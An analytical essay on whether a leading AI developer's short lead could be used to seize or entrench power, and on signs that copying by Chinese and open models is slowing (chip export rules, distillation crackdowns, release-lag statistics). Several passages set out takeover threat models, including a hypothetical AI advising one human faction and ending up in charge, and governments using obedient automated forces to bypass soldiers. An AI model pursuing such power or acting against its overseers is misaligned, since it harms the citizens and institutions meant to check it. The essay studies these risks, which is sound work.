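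Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of AI depend on how quickly people and institutions adapt to it, and that they adapt much more slowly than the models improve. They compare AI with electricity, which factories took decades to use well because they had to reorganise their buildings and work around it. Recent evidence supports this. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

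Slow adoption is a strong objection to the idea that a leader could quickly use a better model to take over an economy or reorganise an army. It applies less to sabotage, which needs no cooperation from the victim, and to the leader's use of AI for its own research, since AI companies adopt their own products much faster than other firms do. Courts, regulators and legislatures, which would need to stop the leader, might also take years to learn to use the same tools. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a burst of rapid progress could temporarily increase the power of political elites, who could use it to capture these institutions.

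Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains why militaries differ so much in how well they use new technology. Some innovations are expensive, and some force a military to reorganise, so having the technology first isn't enough. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies used them better. By the same reasoning, the country with the best AI might not gain the most military benefit from it. But Horowitz's theory also implies that if a military manages a difficult reorganisation first, its rivals will need a long time to copy that reorganisation, even if they can copy the technology in months.

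Physical production also slows a leader down. An AI could design a new drone or missile in days, but the leader would still have to build factories, obtain materials, test prototypes and train people to use the weapon. These steps take much longer than four months in most current programmes, so a rival would have the same AI by the time the leader had a useful number of weapons. Very capable robots could shorten these steps, but the leader would first have to build the robots.

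Other countries and companies would also react. A common view is that AI will develop like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth spread across many projects that trade with and steal from one another. Others would then always be only slightly behind, and coalitions would form against the strongest. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019, AI Impacts) disputes this conclusion. It argues that a leader that keeps its innovations to itself could lengthen its lead while still benefiting from what everyone else publishes.

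In the reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano was sceptical that one project could outgrow the rest of the world. The group had been discussing a team with a budget of $1 billion, which would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity. He noted that even this increase, to about $10 trillion, would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought an AI company that became economically dominant was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start taking other people's. The largest developers have grown since then, but at Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending on compute, about $40 billion a year, reaching $10 trillion would still take a 250-fold increase, far more than a lead of one doubling would provide.

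Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could be decisive, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. For example, he said, if AI research suddenly became more important, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Another participant objected that a project doesn't need to out-produce the world if it can control a small, crucial part of it, such as the strongest armies.

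The group's other historical example supports both sides. A few hundred Spaniards under Cortés, and again under Pizarro, brought down empires of millions. One participant took this as proof of a decisive advantage, while others pointed to the diseases the Spaniards carried and the many local people who joined them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also have local allies. A takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and ending up in charge. If so, slow adoption and slow physical production would matter less, because the leader could use armies and factories that already exist.

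Others can react only if someone notices in time. Governments could see a rival building thousands of missiles, but might not see a company using an unreleased model to plan a campaign or find weaknesses in a network. Coalitions therefore protect better against slow, visible attempts to dominate than against quick, secret ones.

### Keeping power already held

Someone who seizes power needs an advantage over those who would resist, which for an incumbent government means its own citizens and institutions. Such a government already has the police, the army, the tax revenue and the right to issue orders, so it may need no lead over rival AI developers.

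When South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, enough members of parliament got past the soldiers to vote against it, and he lifted it after about six hours. Many of the soldiers were visibly reluctant to use force. Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, succeeded in closing congress in 1992 because the army supported him. Machines that obey every order would make a president less dependent on soldiers' support, and last year's AI models might be good enough to run them.

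An incumbent also has more time. A president can spend a whole term replacing officials, buying surveillance systems and moving decisions from people to software, and doesn't have to finish before a rival developer catches up. Slow adoption delays this but doesn't prevent it. Fast copying may even help the president by making the technology cheaper and available from several suppliers, so that a company that refused to take part would have less power to stop the project.

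Open models still protect people a little, but citizens can't use them to match a state that controls the weapons, the data and most of the computers. Keeping such a state from entrenching itself depends much more on rules about who may command automated forces, officials who can still refuse orders, and courts that can inspect the systems.

A lead of a few months is probably too short for a company to overpower other countries at today's speed of AI progress. It is much less clear that it would be too short for someone plotting to seize power with support inside a state that already relies on automated forces, or for whoever holds the lead during a rapid acceleration. The length of the lead hardly matters for a government that wants to stay in power.

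## Signs that diffusion is slowing

The argument that fast copying makes a dominant developer less dangerous assumes that people would notice a slowdown in copying early enough to respond. This assumption was first tested in late 2026. In the last week of November, technology sites reported that Chinese models might fall nine months behind the American frontier. On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open model, which is Chinese, was 93 days behind. Both figures were defensible because they measure different things.

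### Seven signs and their readings

An outsider can watch at least seven things. The table gives the latest reading for each as of early December 2026.

| Sign | How to measure it | Reading | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer lag on fixed tests | Time since a closed model first reached the best open model's score | About 3 months overall, 6 to 7 for cyber skills | New tests, practice on public tests |
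| Fewer or later open releases | Time between newly pre-trained flagship models with public weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro on time, GLM-5.5 late | Updates to old models keep the count up |
| Growing compute gap | Leaders' spending on computing divided by followers' | Over tenfold between Anthropic and two Chinese rivals combined in 2025 | Rented and smuggled chips |
| Better-hidden reasoning traces | Success rate of attempts to extract them | As low as 0.2% in OpenAI's own tests | Followers switch to another company's models |
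| More capability kept internal | Time between first internal use and release | Six weeks to four months in most known recent cases | Companies rarely disclose the dates |
| Legal limits on open models | Laws that forbid publication or attach conditions to it | Some duties, and some bans on use | A ban on use leaves the weights public |
| Fewer independent developers near the frontier | Companies within a fixed distance of the top score | At least five within 8 ECI points in May 2026 | Some followers depend on the leaders |

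The lag and the number of developers near the frontier measure diffusion itself. The other signs mostly measure its causes, so they can change months earlier.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap between Chinese and American models was around 3% on 9 October, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported Intelligence Index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 28%. In the meantime, Artificial Analysis had changed its tests and Anthropic had released a stronger model, so the jump from 3% to 28% is almost useless as a measure of how fast the gap grew.

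The number of open releases can hide a slowdown, because followers could keep releasing improved versions of existing models for a while even if they had all stopped pre-training new ones. The count itself shows no slowdown. Moonshot, Amazon and Thinking Machines all published weights in November or on 1 December, though there were some signs of caution: Alibaba sold its larger Qwen 4 model only as a service, and Google had not released a new Gemma since April. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, but built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while GLM-5.5, a new model about four times as large, was late. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also an older model with more later-stage training.

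The number of developers near the frontier depends on where the line is drawn. In Epoch AI's May scores, OpenAI led the ECI with 159.4 points. Google, Anthropic and Meta were within 5 points of it, and Moonshot was 7.8 points behind, roughly half a year of progress at the frontier's recent speed. At least five developers were therefore within 8 points of the lead, but they aren't all independent. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments and espionage. They want to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The same division matters if American companies speed up and stop sharing, because a follower that relies on the leader's outputs would then lose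 ground when a rival was most needed.

Followers can also hide a slowdown by switching to other models to copy. Employees of Chinese AI companies say it is becoming almost impossible to extract the full reasoning of the best American models. But Chinese developers are now rushing to distil Google's latest models instead, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

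### The squeeze on Chinese developers' computing power

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. In 2023 it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through foreign affiliates. Many Chinese companies then rented computers in data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

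In mid-November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued a rule to close this route, effective 19 November. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to provide certain companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, using advanced chips covered by American controls. The rule applies if the company or its parent is headquartered in China or another restricted country. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to linked ones, and the rule can cover chips installed long ago. The rule still applies if the company uses an intermediary. It also covers rented computers that train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License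 Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The same rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. BIS will decide case by case.

The limit makes large pre-training runs much harder, because they need many closely connected chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, 750 of them would need about seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates went into Kimi K2.5, and about seven years for GPT-5. Without a licence, a Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run experiments or improve an existing model, and might be able to rent more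 from several unconnected data centres.

Moonshot is one of the most exposed companies because it rents most of the computing it uses for training and prefers overseas providers. According to the Reuters report *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times, the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe, although the licence requirement applies there too.

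If the public depended only on Moonshot and the time between its releases grew from six months to 12, the daily average lag would increase by three months, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last one.

Z.ai has delayed GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. One of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to better protection against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware attributed the delay to reduced access to chips, which simplifies the source's account. Tencent also announced a delay to its next model, according to an analyst's television interview relayed in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

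Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects limits on distillation to affect updates to existing models first, since these rely on later-stage training. He expects limits on rented computers to have a major effect on pre-training for new flagships (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). His account fits the Z.ai case fairly well, though a flagship also needs later-stage training.

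Chinese developers are turning to domestic chips. DeepSeek is adopting Huawei's Ascend processors and moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN. Z.ai also works with Huawei, and the head of MiniMax told staff on 20 November that the company would speed up its use of Huawei and Alibaba chips. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that domestic chips would support all of Alibaba's training.

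Huawei's AI chips are much less powerful than Nvidia's. Its forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, while Tom's Hardware lists 35 to 50 × 10^15 for Nvidia's Rubin. On paper, one Rubin is about 18 to 25 times as fast. China could compensate by using more chips, but its biggest chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the best production equipment. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

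The overall compute gap is large, but nobody has measured how much it has grown since the rule. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. In April, Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute had not changed much over time, and noted the lack of good data on companies' total budgets. The reports from November are mostly forecasts from unnamed people. They are plausible and agree with public statements by Chinese companies, but the most important deadline was still more than two months away when Raschka made his assessment.

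### Where the nine-month estimate came from

The nine-month figure comes from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, published on 25 November. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, one source told The Information about an estimate made inside DeepSeek that the gap with the best American models could grow to nine months, from three to six months now, if American companies completely blocked distillation.

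The estimate was conditional, came from one company through one person, and concerned distillation rather than chips. Two days later, Tom's Hardware kept the condition in the text of its article, but wrote in the headline that Chinese models might fall behind by "up to nine months" and listed export controls alongside the distillation crackdown. By 29 November, Parekh (2026) had published an animation in the technology newsletter *AI* in which the American lead simply grows from 3–6 months to nine.

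A gap of nine months without distillation is credible. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without it, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, and doubling the midpoint of the three-to-six-month range gives nine months. American companies now spend more than half of their computing on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the article. Distillation could have a large effect because it lets a follower learn from the results without repeating all that work.

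The formula for the lag gives a similar answer. If a follower's compute grows fivefold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls three- to sixfold a year, an extra four and a half months of lag corresponds to losing a three- to fourfold saving in compute. That is within the several-fold saving that Epoch AI attributes to distillation. But all these estimates depend on similar assumptions about the current gap or about distillation, so their agreement is only moderate support.

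"Up to" is misleading because nine months isn't a ceiling. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could fall 15 to 25 months behind if it lost the benefit of distillation and its compute stopped growing, though Chinese companies will keep buying domestic chips. A partial block on distillation would lead to a delay of less than nine months.

### Why three and nine months can both be right

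Raschka's figure describes existing models, while the DeepSeek estimate forecasts what would happen under a condition that did not yet hold in December, when Moonshot still had other American models to learn from.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model behind the three-month lag estimate, also came out before the new chip rule. Moonshot reportedly trained it heavily on the outputs of GPT-6 Astra, before OpenAI strengthened its protections in November. Its short lag therefore reflects conditions in summer and early autumn. The next Chinese models will be better evidence of the restrictions' effect.

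Even if the restrictions are working, the lag in Raschka's series can't reach nine months before 1 June 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1, which was released on 1 September 2026, so the lag runs from that date. It would reach six months on 1 March 2027 if no better open model appeared. Other measures could reach nine months sooner, especially in cyber skills, where Epoch AI had already found a lag of six to seven months in October.

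### Legal limits on open models

The Trump administration has barred civilian government agencies from using DeepSeek's products, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. The ban doesn't stop anyone else from downloading DeepSeek's weights, but it affects some people who might want a model from outside the American industry, such as officials checking an American supplier's work.

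Other laws regulate the models themselves. The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they are classed as posing a systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was below this limit, but larger open models may exceed it. Developers of models classed as a systemic risk must assess and reduce risks, which makes publication more expensive but does not forbid it. The November chip rule also repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had already said it would not enforce. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted models with public weights.

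A law that let a regulator block the publication of weights would be a much stronger sign of slower diffusion. The tests that Amodei proposes for all sufficiently capable models could block publication if a model failed them. If the tests also delayed every developer's releases by three months, the published lag would stay the same, but anyone who needed a follower's weights would be three months further behind the leader's best internal model. The dates on which companies finish and publish their models are therefore a better guide than the lag to a law's effect on open release.

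### How many releases it takes to detect a slowdown

Suppose a new flagship open model comes out every three months, with an average lag of four months at release. The lags in Raschka's five examples range from about two to six months, with a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of about 1.5 months. If lags follow a bell curve with that spread, about 9% of releases will be more than six months behind by chance.

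An observer who raised the alarm whenever a release took more than six months to copy would have a false alarm about once every three years. Waiting for two such releases in a row would reduce this to about once every 30 years. If the true average jumped to nine months, 98% of releases would take more than six months to copy, so the next two releases would be enough to raise the alarm about 95% of the time. Those two releases would arrive within six months.

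However, the average can't jump like that, because a lag grows by at most one month per month. Suppose instead that followers progress at half the leader's speed until they are nine months behind.

| Months after the slowdown begins | Average lag at release | Chance that this release exceeds 6 months | Chance that the alarm has gone off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 months | 37% | Too early for two releases |
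| 6 | 7 months | 75% | 28% |
| 9 | 8.5 months | 95% | 72% |
| 12 | 9 months | 98% | 96% |

The observer would probably need three releases and might need four, which would take nine to 12 months. The example leaves out models already in training when diffusion slowed, which could add another few months. It also assumes that the tests don't change.

Slower releases would make a slowdown in diffusion harder to detect. If followers published a flagship model every six months instead of every three, only two would appear in the first year, and the chance of an alarm by month 12 would fall from 96% to 73%. So a compute squeeze like the one Moonshot expects would lengthen the lag and leave fewer measurements of it.

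An observer could instead track the best open model's lag every day, without waiting for a new release. But the lag is normally about seven months just before a release, because it starts at about four months when the previous model comes out and grows by three before the next one. A lag of nine months would therefore be unusual but not conclusive. Daily tracking is better for detecting a complete stop than a moderate slowdown.

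### Whether the warning would come in time

A warning that took nine to 12 months to arrive would come too late to stop the quickest ways of using a lead, such as sabotaging a rival, staging a coup with support inside the state or signing contracts for scarce chips. It could interfere only with slower projects, such as building data centres or changing laws. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, the leader's advantage would grow from twofold to more than fourfold in the first nine months.

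The main objection to relying on the lag as a warning is that it might grow noticeably only after the leader has pulled away. The capability gap changes sooner, but a leader that keeps its best model private can pull away without changing either measurement.

People can watch the causes of diffusion instead of waiting for its results. The chip rule's text was public from the start, and the rule took effect more than six months before Raschka's series could show a nine-month lag. A company's decision to stop publishing weights would be visible just as quickly.

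Early signs can also make later evidence more convincing. Suppose an observer estimates a 10% chance that the average lag has grown to nine months. A single release more than six months behind would raise that estimate to about 54%. If the observer had already raised it to 50% because of the chip rule, the same release would raise it to about 91%. The early sign could therefore let the observer reach similar confidence one release sooner, or about three months, but only if the observer gave it the right weight.

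The record of chip restrictions suggests giving these signs moderate weight. The controls of 2022 and 2023 did not make Chinese models fall steadily further behind, because Chinese companies found other ways to get computing power and learned from American models. They may do so again. Alarm is more reasonable now than it was in 2023, because Washington and American developers are restricting rented chips and distillation at the same time, but nobody can say whether Chinese models will end up five months behind or 12.

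Outward signs, such as the chip rule and the release dates of Chinese models, are least useful for tracking capability that stays inside a company. They would not show that an American developer had made its own research several times faster. To learn that, outsiders would need reports from independent evaluators inside the companies.

Concentration can also become dangerous without diffusion slowing. If AI progress sped up sharply, even a constant four-month lag could become dangerous without any of the usual signs of slower copying, and a government that already controls the police and army might not need a lead at all. But a longer lag for Chinese and open models would not necessarily give one American company a dangerous lead over the others, since the leading American developers are often only weeks apart. The longer lag would do more to weaken people who depend on open models, and foreign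 states that want to resist American pressure.

Those people might not be able to do much in response to an early warning. The US government is best placed to reverse the chip restrictions, but it introduced them to keep advanced computing away from China. Its officials would probably see a nine-month lag as a success.
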